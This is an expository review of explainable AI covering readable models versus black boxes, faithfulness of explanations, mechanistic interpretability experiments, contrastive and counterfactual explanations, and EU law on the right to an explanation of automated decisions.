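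The hospitals needed to know who would die without treatment, but the data showed only who died after it. A hospital that used such a model to decide on admissions might have sent asthma patients home without the care that had been keeping them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps about pregnant women, who may also receive more aggressive care. They chose logistic regression for use on patients, although it was less accurate.

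Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their GAM on 14,199 patients from the project, and the asthma pattern appeared again. This time an expert could delete or redraw the asthma term. The curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Researchers on the original project had missed these two patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

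This is good evidence that reading a model can reveal dangerous faults, but the method has limits. Deleting the asthma term sets the effect of asthma to zero, which is still too low. The right number can't be estimated from the data because so few asthma patients went without intensive care, so an expert has to guess it. The asthma rule was also easy to catch because it was absurd, and other features of the curves are harder to judge. The risk jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and the second may reflect different treatment of the very old or a flaw in the model. They can't tell which explanation is true, and they warn against reading the curves as causal.

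The case also did not include a comparison of readable models with post-hoc explanations. A plot of the neural network's average output with and without asthma might have revealed the same problem.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) assert an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. They say that the best-performing methods are often the least transparent, and that clear ones such as decision trees are less accurate. But they also describe Caruana's models as comparable to the best unreadable ones. On the pneumonia data, the GAM with pairs had an AUC of 0.858, slightly above the 0.849 of the best black box in the comparison.

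Saeed and Omlin (2021) say in *Explainable AI (XAI): A Systematic Meta-Survey of Current Challenges and Future Opportunities* that complex models can be more accurate when the function to be learned is complex and there is enough varied data to learn it.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and explainability a myth, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. DARPA had illustrated the trade-off with a graph, but Rudin points out that the graph wasn't based on any data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

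Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. A finite dataset rarely singles out one best model, and random forests, neural networks and other methods often reach about the same accuracy on the same data, even though they work differently and disagree about individual cases. Rudin uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models within some margin of the best, and argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The argument is plausible but not a proof, as Rudin more or less admits. A large set could consist entirely of complicated models, and even if a simple one exists, finding it can be computationally very hard. The theory therefore needs to be tested in experiments.

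Until recently, the experiments mostly supported Rudin's view. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common models on 20 datasets and found "no strict trade-off". *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently did better, though neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features.

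The most successful readable method is probably the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a generalized additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM had a mean AUC of 0.908 on 24 real datasets, compared with 0.909 for LightGBM, a popular black box that adds up hundreds of trees.

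The picture changes with tabular foundation models. These are large networks that developers train in advance, mostly on artificial tables, and that can then make predictions about a new table without further training. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the full ranking of 99 entries on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, and sets an untuned random forest at 1,000. These are some of the results:

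| Method | Can people read it? | Elo | Average cut in error available from the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), tuned and ensembled | No | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | Yes, one term at a time | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost, default settings | No | 1,209 | 20.8% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |

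By the usual Elo formula, tuned XGBoost should beat the tuned EBM on about 65% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. Elo ignores the size of each win, but the last column suggests that the gap to the foundation models is also large. When *TabArena* (2025) appeared, a neural network called RealMLP led the table, but by the end of October 2026 it had dropped to 21st. Rudin's denial of the trade-off has held up fairly well against the black boxes of 2018, but not against the best ones of 2026.

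### How readable the accurate ones are

The EBM's place in that table also depends on a broad definition of readable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and sorted them by Lipton's senses of transparency. EBMs were one of the two best methods for predicting numbers, but the paper classes them as decomposable rather than simulatable, meaning that a person can inspect each term but isn't expected to work through the whole model.

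Caruana and colleagues had already faced this problem. Their second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, they presented only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. Those terms are a faithful account of part of the sum, but the model as a whole is not simple.

Single terms can be hard to read as well. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and heat maps of accurate GAMs are often so jagged that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike's alternative uses 15 terms, each limited to one smooth hill or dip. Its error was roughly 27% higher than that of an EBM with pairs on California house prices (0.589 against 0.462) and roughly 34% higher on bicycle rentals (66.0 against 49.4), though Koike describes its accuracy as close to that of such models on some datasets.

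Even among readable models, there seems to be a trade-off between accuracy and brevity. How much accuracy is worth giving up for a shorter model depends partly on whether people understand shorter models better, which researchers have tested in experiments.

### No readable model writes an essay

The main objection to Rudin's programme is that no readable model can do what large language models do. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features in combination. Language is an extreme case of this. A GAM with one curve for each word's count would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. Covering every pair of words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would add about 1.25 billion terms, and the two sentences would still score the same because they contain the same pairs.

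One reply is to let language models write essays but keep them out of decisions about bail or credit. Rudin suggests two rules. The first would prohibit deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. The second, weaker rule would require any organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task.

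The first rule becomes less useful as black boxes improve. A bank that could show that a foundation model predicted defaults slightly better than any GAM would be free to use it, unless the regulator decided how much accuracy the bank should give up for interpretability. The second rule avoids this problem because it requires the bank to disclose the difference in accuracy, so others can judge whether it justifies using an opaque model.

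A system could also combine the two kinds of model. A language model could extract facts such as "has asthma" from a patient's notes, and a GAM could use those facts to calculate the patient's risk. The extraction would remain opaque, but a doctor could check each fact against the notes. Black boxes can also help people build readable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to choose which pairs of features a GAM should include.

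The other reply is to build readable parts into large networks. Rudin's example is a network that classifies pictures of birds. During training, its last stage collects parts of the pictures as prototypes, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network then measures how similar parts of a new picture are to each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities to score each species. The prototypes it displays are therefore the ones it used to classify the picture. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from.

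But only the last stage is readable. An ordinary neural network still computes the similarity, so a person can see that this throat was scored as similar to that one, but not whether the score was based on the colour, the texture or the background. *XNNTab* (2025) applies the same general idea to data in tables. Its network beat readable models on nearly all the datasets tested, and scored slightly below XGBoost on one of them. Both networks produce one label or number per case, whereas a language model produces a long series of words, each of which depends on those before it, so a person would have far more readable parts to follow.

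## The view that a good explanation is faithful to what the model computes

When nobody can read a model directly, people have to rely on explanations that may be false. Some researchers hold that an explanation must above all be faithful, meaning true of the model, because people act on it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the model reached it. A clumsy explanation might have made the judge suspicious, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a convincing, false one may be the worst outcome.

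### Why approval cannot measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility, or don't say which of the two they are measuring.

They argue that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, because raters don't know how the model works and wouldn't need the explanation if they did. This is slightly overstated, since people can often check an answer they could not have found themselves. But checking an explanation requires evidence from the model, which someone who only reads the explanation doesn't have.

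Judging an explanation by whether it highlights the words people think should matter has a similar flaw. The newsgroup classifier described earlier relied on "Posting" and "Host" to recognise posts about atheism. A rater looking for religious words would have marked down the explanation that revealed this reliance.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject people's performance at a task as a measure of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would find the content words more convincing, so they would accept more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones, even though every explanation was false. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that task performance matters for judging usefulness. But an engineer who studied the highlighted words to repair the model would learn nothing about it.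 Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as separate qualities that complement one another.

Some researchers had treated attention weights, which show how much a network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that "inherent interpretability", the idea that a model is interpretable by design, is a claim that needs testing. Their warning is fair for attention, but it has less force against Rudin's list of three rules, because the rules a person reads are the whole computation.

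### A matter of degree

In 2020, researchers tended to treat faithfulness as all or nothing and to refute each explanation method with a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely, because an explanation that simplifies a model leaves something out, and the omission will matter for some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for a graded measure that people could use to judge when an explanation is faithful enough to use.

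How faithful an explanation is might depend on the model and the task, so a method might work for film reviews but not for question answering. It might also depend on the input. For example, the surrogate 3a + 2b − 6 is safe to use near (2, 3) but not at (4, 5). Jacovi and Goldberg left it to others to develop a measure of faithfulness.

### Same outputs, different steps

Suppose two programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The first keeps a running total. The second multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. For n = 4, the first program goes through 1, 3, 6 and 10, while the second computes 5, then 20, then 10. They return the same answer for every n.

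An explanation saying that the second program keeps a running total would predict every output correctly but be wrong about how the program works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would call it behaviourally faithful, because it gives the same outputs, but not explanatorily faithful, because its steps differ from the program's. They define explanatory faithfulness for networks as the extent to which the activations sᵢ that an explanation implies at each layer i match the network's actual activations xᵢ over a given range of inputs.

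The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose both programs run on a device that can store numbers only up to 255 and then starts again from 0. They agree up to n = 15. At n = 16, the program that keeps a running total correctly returns 136, but the second program computes 272, which the device stores as 16, and returns 8. Someone who had checked the first 15 answers and believed that the second program kept a running total would not predict this error.

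Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption without defending it, and the two programs are a counterexample. Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs cannot establish that an explanation describes the steps correctly.

### Changing Texas to California

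Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts, aims for faithful explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define its explanations as ones that concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace causes step by step without gaps, and make predictions that could be false.

Researchers test these explanations by intervention, which means changing something inside the network and watching what happens. Intervention would distinguish the two programs, because adding 1 to the running total just before the last step of the first program adds 1 to the answer, while adding 1 to the product in the second adds only a half.

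Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three criteria from Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents something, such as Texas:

- The pattern carries information about whether the input involves Texas.
- The network uses that information, so removing it makes the network worse at its task.
- Putting the pattern in the wrong place makes the network treat some other input as if it involved Texas.

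In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. When given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin from its training text.

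Because single neurons respond to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a more readable stand-in, called a replacement model. Each of its 30 million features is active only occasionally, often in response to one recognisable concept. The researchers traced which features raised or lowered which others for this prompt, removed the unimportant ones and grouped the rest by meaning. The resulting diagram showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut operating alongside these two steps.

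The diagram described the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

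This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step for Texas, since a direct link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of the indirect effects in these diagrams may not exist in the original model, and that some of their checks succeed trivially because of how they intervene. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, which do not have this problem. They report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successes capture a small fraction of what the model does.

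Other researchers have since found the same step elsewhere. *ADAG* (2026) traced the question about Dallas in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, and altered one group of features at a time. Altering a group labeled "Dallas Texas" left Austin with a probability of 52.7%, while altering many other groups left it at about 96%. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested 100 questions of this form, half with a US state as the missing step and half with a country. An automatic method found a group of features for the missing step in 97 of them. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activity made it more likely. The finding about capitals therefore looks solid, but researchers return to capitals partly because the steps are easy to guess in advance.

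### Choosing between rival explanations

Testing explanations by intervention does not always rule out all but one. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid explanations that contradicted each other. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of "explanatory virtues" taken from several traditions in the philosophy of science. They define these virtues as properties that reliably indicate truth.

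| Virtue | What it means for an explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It gives a high probability to the data that researchers fitted it to |
| Precision | It makes narrow, risky predictions |
| Prior | It is probable given background theory |
| Descriptiveness | It fits each observation taken alone |
| Co-explanation | It fits the observations together better than one by one |
| Power and unification | Its predictions are narrow for single observations (power) and connect different ones (unification) |
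| Consistency | It contains no contradiction |
| Simplicity | It needs few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | It gives a high probability to new data |
| Falsifiability | It makes predictions that a test could refute |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes to it make it worse |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles |

Most of these have a formula. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, co-explanation is

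log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose two lamps are both on, and each is on half the time. Under an explanation E in which one switch controls both lamps, the probability that both are on is 1/2, while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the score is 1 bit. An explanation with two independent switches scores 0.

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises log P(x | E) − k(E), its fit to the data minus its complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate this with an example from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves during her daughter's yearly visit to Hades. The myth is falsifiable, and false, since it implies that winter arrives everywhere at once. But a storyteller could replace Demeter with any other god without changing the myth's predictions. In the real explanation,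 the tilt of the Earth's axis, every detail helps account for the seasons.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi scored four methods to see what researchers value in practice. All four did well on falsifiability, and they are generally meant to be accurate, but researchers often neglect simplicity, co-explanation, unification and general laws. For example, people who trace circuits, the groups of parts that carry out one task, mostly study each circuit alone. They seldom ask how circuits combine or which ones to expect in a new network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

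The method they find most promising, compact proofs, turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy. When they wrote, nobody knew how to do this for much larger models.

The scores are the two authors' judgements of four methods, not the results of a survey of researchers. Some of the virtues on the list may also not indicate truth. Simplicity has been a good guide in physics, but there is no obvious reason why training would produce a network whose true explanation is the simpler of two candidates. The authors count simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the three most important virtues for choosing between explanations, but they say the field has not settled how to measure simplicity.

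### The shortest account that is faithful enough

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn the choice between explanations into an optimisation problem. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine, to require that explanations of a model's parts add up to an explanation of its behaviour. They then measure the cost of an explanation in bits:

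cost = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs to match the model

The second term is small when the explanation is faithful. Gauderis and colleagues have the user set a minimum level of faithfulness, and the best explanation is the least complex one that reaches it. They don't minimise the sum of the two terms because a very short explanation could then have a low sum even if it were wrong.

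To reach that level, an explanation must let someone reconstruct what each part of the model does, within a set margin of error, as well as match the model's overall outputs. For the second program, "it multiplies n by n + 1, then halves the result" passes this test. "It adds the numbers from 1 to n" fails because it gives the right output but not the steps the program takes.

A model may have no short explanation in its original form, so the account also includes "compressive refinement", which reorganises a model into simpler parts without changing its function. For example, a network that names animals and their colours might use all its parts for both jobs. A refinement would separate the jobs so that a person could study each one alone.

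A shorter description can be harder to understand. The network that used a Fourier transform to do clock arithmetic had a concise method that few people would recognise. Gauderis and colleagues therefore count a refinement as an improvement only if it simplifies the model's description more than it makes the parts harder to interpret.

The strict definition of refinement preserves what each original part does, but in practice Gauderis and colleagues allow a looser version that compares only the function of the whole model. The looser version could replace a running total with multiplication and halving, even though explanatory faithfulness is meant to distinguish between such methods. The paper is also theoretical, and automating the search for refinements remains future work.

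### An account too large to read

If faithfulness were all that mattered, the best explanation of an output would be a complete record of the calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a proof that the model gives this output for this input. The record is accurate, precise and causal at every step. But for a language model as large as Kimi K3, the record for even one token would be far too long for anyone to read.

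Selective accounts can also be large. For the question about Dallas, the attribution graph in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) contains 1,182 features, even after filtering by influence. A version edited by hand for publication has 22, about 2% of them. The shorter version is readable because someone chose what to leave out, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that their own simplified diagrams depend on similar subjective choices.

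One reply is that the right level of detail depends on the explanation's purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". Steering a model may require only a rough account, while guaranteeing its safety requires a much finer one. Gauderis and colleagues build the same idea into their threshold. This seems right, but it changes the view, because faithfulness becomes a minimum that every explanation has to meet and other qualities decide among those that meet it.

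The reply also assumes that a short enough faithful account exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a version of this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism. Its weak form is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems such as neural networks, given good explanations and enough time. However, a network may rely on "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true and ask others to prove or refute it. Researchers can also test it bit by bit, for instance with natural language autoencoders, which try to put activations into words.

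### True of the model, false of the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about what it predicts, such as a disease or the weather. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that a faithful explanation of a reliable model is not enough for this. The paper describes a chain in which the explanation approximates the model and the model approximates a real phenomenon. Scientists check that the model is reliable by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and that the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither check tests whether the model reaches its answers in the way that the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

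Better models and better explanations would not close this gap. Suppose a child builds a triangle out of blocks, with one block in the first row, two in the second and so on. A model that multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result will always predict the number of blocks after n rows correctly, and a perfect explanation of the model will describe the multiplication and the halving, even though the child did neither. Oh and Jin also apply the argument to mechanistic interpretability, since a more detailed account of a network's circuits gives more information only about the network.

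Some philosophers reply that a good record of tracking the world is enough to justify certain beliefs. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions, though not for claims about causes or mechanisms. On their view, a scientist may believe a reliable model's forecast without knowing why it is right. A faithful explanation can still suggest how the phenomenon might work, but they think the suggestion deserves attention only if it fits prior theory, agrees with evidence from better-known systems or can be tested by experiment.

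Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. They adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. Networks also predict new cases very well, so by the same reasoning their internal structure probably corresponds to something real. The blocks show that this doesn't always hold for a model's steps, because two procedures can be mathematically equivalent, and then their agreement is no miracle. The argument is more persuasive about what a model represents. It would be odd if a network could answer questions about hundreds of cities and their state capitals when nothing inside it corresponded to the states.

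Oh and Jin's argument limits what scientists can conclude from a faithful explanation, but it does not show that the explanation is a bad account of the model. An explanation of the pneumonia model that replaced its asthma rule with something medically sensible would have been closer to the truth about asthma, but it would have hidden the fault from the doctors who needed to find it.

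## The view that a good explanation answers the question a person asked

An explanation can be faithful but useless to the person who asked for it. If a driver asks a mechanic why the car won't start this morning, a correct account of how engines burn petrol doesn't help, because the driver wants to know what has changed since yesterday.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) makes the fullest case that explaining is something people do with one another, and that AI researchers should learn from the philosophers and psychologists who study it. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from those fields and found that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Those intuitions are a poor guide because the people who build a model understand it far better than the people who need it explained.

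### What people expect when they ask why

People usually want to know why one thing happened and not another, even if they mention only one of them. Miller calls the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut, but not when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either choice.

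People also expect an explanation to give only one or two causes. Psychologists have studied how people explain a fatal car crash described in a few paragraphs, and a diagram of that short story contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. People tend to choose causes that are abnormal or deliberate, or that explain why one thing happened rather than another. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but faulty seals are a better explanation because there is oxygen at every launch.

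People find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A student who asks why they scored only 50% on an exam will not be content to hear that most students scored about 50%. Explaining why most students scored that would help, and explaining where this student lost marks would help more. Miller sums this up as "probabilities probably don't matter", which overstates the evidence, but immediately adds that truth and likelihood do matter.

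Finally, people expect an explanation to fit what they already know. In one experiment, participants read a police report about someone charged with assault after a school fight, then explained the assault to a partner. They chose causes they thought the partner had not heard about. People are also more likely to accept explanations that agree with their existing beliefs, which is less desirable because those beliefs may be wrong.

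Most of this evidence comes from stories about people, accidents and illnesses, so applying it to AI is an inference. But specialists seem to accept the general point. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, asked clinicians, developers and theorists to rate published definitions of an explanation in medical AI. Many said this was difficult because the answer depends on who needs the explanation and why.

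### Why-questions and their contrasts

The philosophical version of this view is older than the field of explainable AI. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and described each why-question by three parts:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

The topic, P, is what happened. The contrast class, X, is a set of alternatives that includes P. The relevance relation, R, determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate it rather than the pear (Eve offered him an apple) or why he ate it rather than refusing. The relevance relation can also change, so "Why does the blood circulate?" can be answered by citing the heart's pumping or the body's need for oxygen.

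An answer of the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A" claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, and that A is true and relevant. A question can therefore rest on a false assumption. For example, nobody can explain why a bank approved Ben rather than Carla if it approved both.

Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the fact being explained over the alternatives, and whether some other answer makes it irrelevant. Suppose a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, but only because women tend to apply to departments that reject more people. Within each department, the rates are about equal. If the university rejected Janet, "Janet applied to the history department" is a better explanation than "Janet is a woman", which adds nothing once we know the department. Van Fraassen offers no formula for combining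 these criteria and is less confident about them than about his account of how why-questions are structured.

Critics have objected that van Fraassen's theory doesn't properly limit the relevance relation R, so almost anything could count as a relevant reason in some context. Van Fraassen allows even witches' spells to be relevant when someone asks what led up to an event, and leaves them to be rejected later, when the answers are evaluated. For AI, this means that a person's question can determine which true answer is best but can't make a false answer good.

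The philosopher Peter Lipton gives a more specific rule in *Making a Difference*. (A different Lipton wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.) To explain why P happened rather than Q, we need a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year. It does not explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not, but India's failure to store food might.

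The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a different rule: cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. His example was a decision to go to Monash University rather than Oxford, explained by an invitation from Monash. Peter Lipton supposes that Oxford had sent an invitation too. Monash's invitation would still have caused the visit to Monash and would not have caused a visit to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test. But it no longer explains the choice, because being invited is no longer a difference between the two cases.

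Peter Lipton admits that this rule is too simple. Real cases usually differ in several ways, and some of the differences may work against each other. Not every question is contrastive, either. Miller reports that people ask only for contrastive explanations, but according to *In Memoriam Peter Lipton*, Lipton never claimed that every request for an explanation has to be contrastive.

### One refusal with two right answers

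Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score:

score = income + 5 × (years in current job) − 2 × (debt)

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 30. Ana earns €40,000, owes €10,000 and has just started a new job, so her score is 40 + 0 − 20 = 20 and the bank refuses her. She knows that the bank approved her friend Ben this year and her own application last year.

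| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Debt | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, this year | 40 | 0 | 10 | 20 | Refused |
| Ben, this year | 40 | 0 | 3 | 34 | Approved |
| Ana, last year | 40 | 4 | 10 | 40 | Approved |

If Ana asks why the bank refused her but approved Ben, the answer is her debt. Her new job doesn't explain the difference, because Ben has a new job too. If she asks why the bank refused her this year after approving her last year, the answer is her new job. Her debt doesn't explain that difference, because it hasn't changed. Both answers describe the same model and the same refusal, but each would be the wrong answer to the other question.

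A list of what each entry added to the score (40, 0 and −20) would be completely faithful, but it would show a zero for the job, the entry Ana needs to know about if she is comparing this year with last year.

In practice, Ana might ask, "Why did you refuse me?" The bank would then have to ask her what she had expected, or guess. Miller suggests using the normal case as the foil. If a model has classed a patient as having glaucoma, the foil might be a typical person without the disease. An explanation based on such a guess will sometimes answer a different question from the one the person meant.

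### The nearest input that would have changed the output

Peter Lipton thought that a question comparing two people is often about only one of them. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we often want to know what would have been different about Smith if Smith had stayed well. The ideal experiment would compare Smith with a healthy version of Smith. No doctor can do that, but anyone who can query a model can do the equivalent by changing one entry on Ana's form and running the model again.

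This is the idea behind counterfactual explanations. They take the output the person wanted as the foil and look for an input that would have produced it. There is rarely a single answer, a difficulty that Peter Lipton, following Lewis, noticed in questions that reason backwards from effects to causes. If the bank had approved Ana, for example, she might have earned €50,000, owed only €5,000 or spent two years in her job. There are also endless combinations, such as earning €4,000 more and owing €3,000 less.

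The usual solution is to choose the input closest to the real one. Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out the formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real input, x′ is the candidate, f is the model and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term penalises candidates that miss that output, and the second penalises those far from the real input. The distance d divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature usually varies between people, and adds up the results. Without this division, a change of 5,000 euros would add far more to the distance than a change of two years.

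Suppose the MADs are 10 for income, 3 for years in the job and 4 for debt. The distances for the three simple changes are then:

- Earning €10,000 more: 10/10 = 1
- Spending two more years in the job: 2/3 ≈ 0.67
- Owing €5,000 less: 5/4 = 1.25

No combination does better than 0.67, so the explanation is that the bank would have approved Ana if she had been in her job for two years. The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching a score of 30. With λ = 0.01, the search would return about 1.3 years and a score of 26.7, which is still a refusal. With λ = 1, the score would be 29.97, so the search has to keep raising λ until the score is close enough to 30.

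The explanation depends heavily on the measure of distance, and can change even when Ana and the model stay the same. If debts varied more among the bank's customers, with a MAD of 10, owing €5,000 less would have a distance of only 0.5, and the explanation would switch from Ana's job to her debt.

The nearest input may also be one that the person cannot reach. Ana can pay off some debt, but she can't make two years pass faster. Hashemi and colleagues describe a version by Ustun and colleagues that searches only among feasible actions and never proposes changing something like a person's race. It measures the size of an action by the largest move the person makes in the population's ranking on any one feature. Suppose each extra €1,000 of income moves Ana by 2 percentage points in the income ranking, and each €1,000 less of debt moves her by 4 in the debt ranking. The smallest action that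 gets her to 30 is then to earn €5,000 more and owe €2,500 less. This measure favours spreading the change over several features, while Wachter's version, which added the changes together, put the whole change on one.

A bank could show Ana several of these answers, but somebody would still have to choose which ones. Few researchers have checked which choices help people. Hashemi and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 21% of the papers on counterfactual explanations included user tests of their methods.

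### What a refused person is owed in the EU

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's credit too poor. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also supplied a score that suggested CK's credit was very good. The dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what explanation a person in CK's position can demand.

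The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them is fully automated. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had said this should include the mathematical formula and the values it assigned to CK. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company cannot meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even if the company's system is complicated, the person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" that is clear enough to show which personal data the company used.

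The judges based this on the explanation's purpose. People have a right to contest an automated decision, and they cannot do so properly without understanding the reasons for it. This is close to Miller's view of explanation, since the person's purpose determines what the company has to provide. But the word "actually" also makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so the agency has to explain how it reached the real assessment and why that differed from the score it sent to CK.

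The judgment also allows counterfactual explanations, though it does not use the term. The Vienna court may find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result. The judges do not require this, and they do not say which of the many possible variations the agency should mention. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A national law cannot replace this weighing with a general rule that excludes such information.

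Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a related right for people affected by decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made the final decision. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this right was to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 depends on the Act's definition of those systems, so anyone relying on it may need to check the amended text.

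### Likely explanations and lovely ones

An explanation that suits its audience may not be the one most likely to be true. *In Memoriam Peter Lipton* describes Lipton's distinction between the likeliest explanation, which is the most probable, and the loveliest, which would increase our understanding the most.

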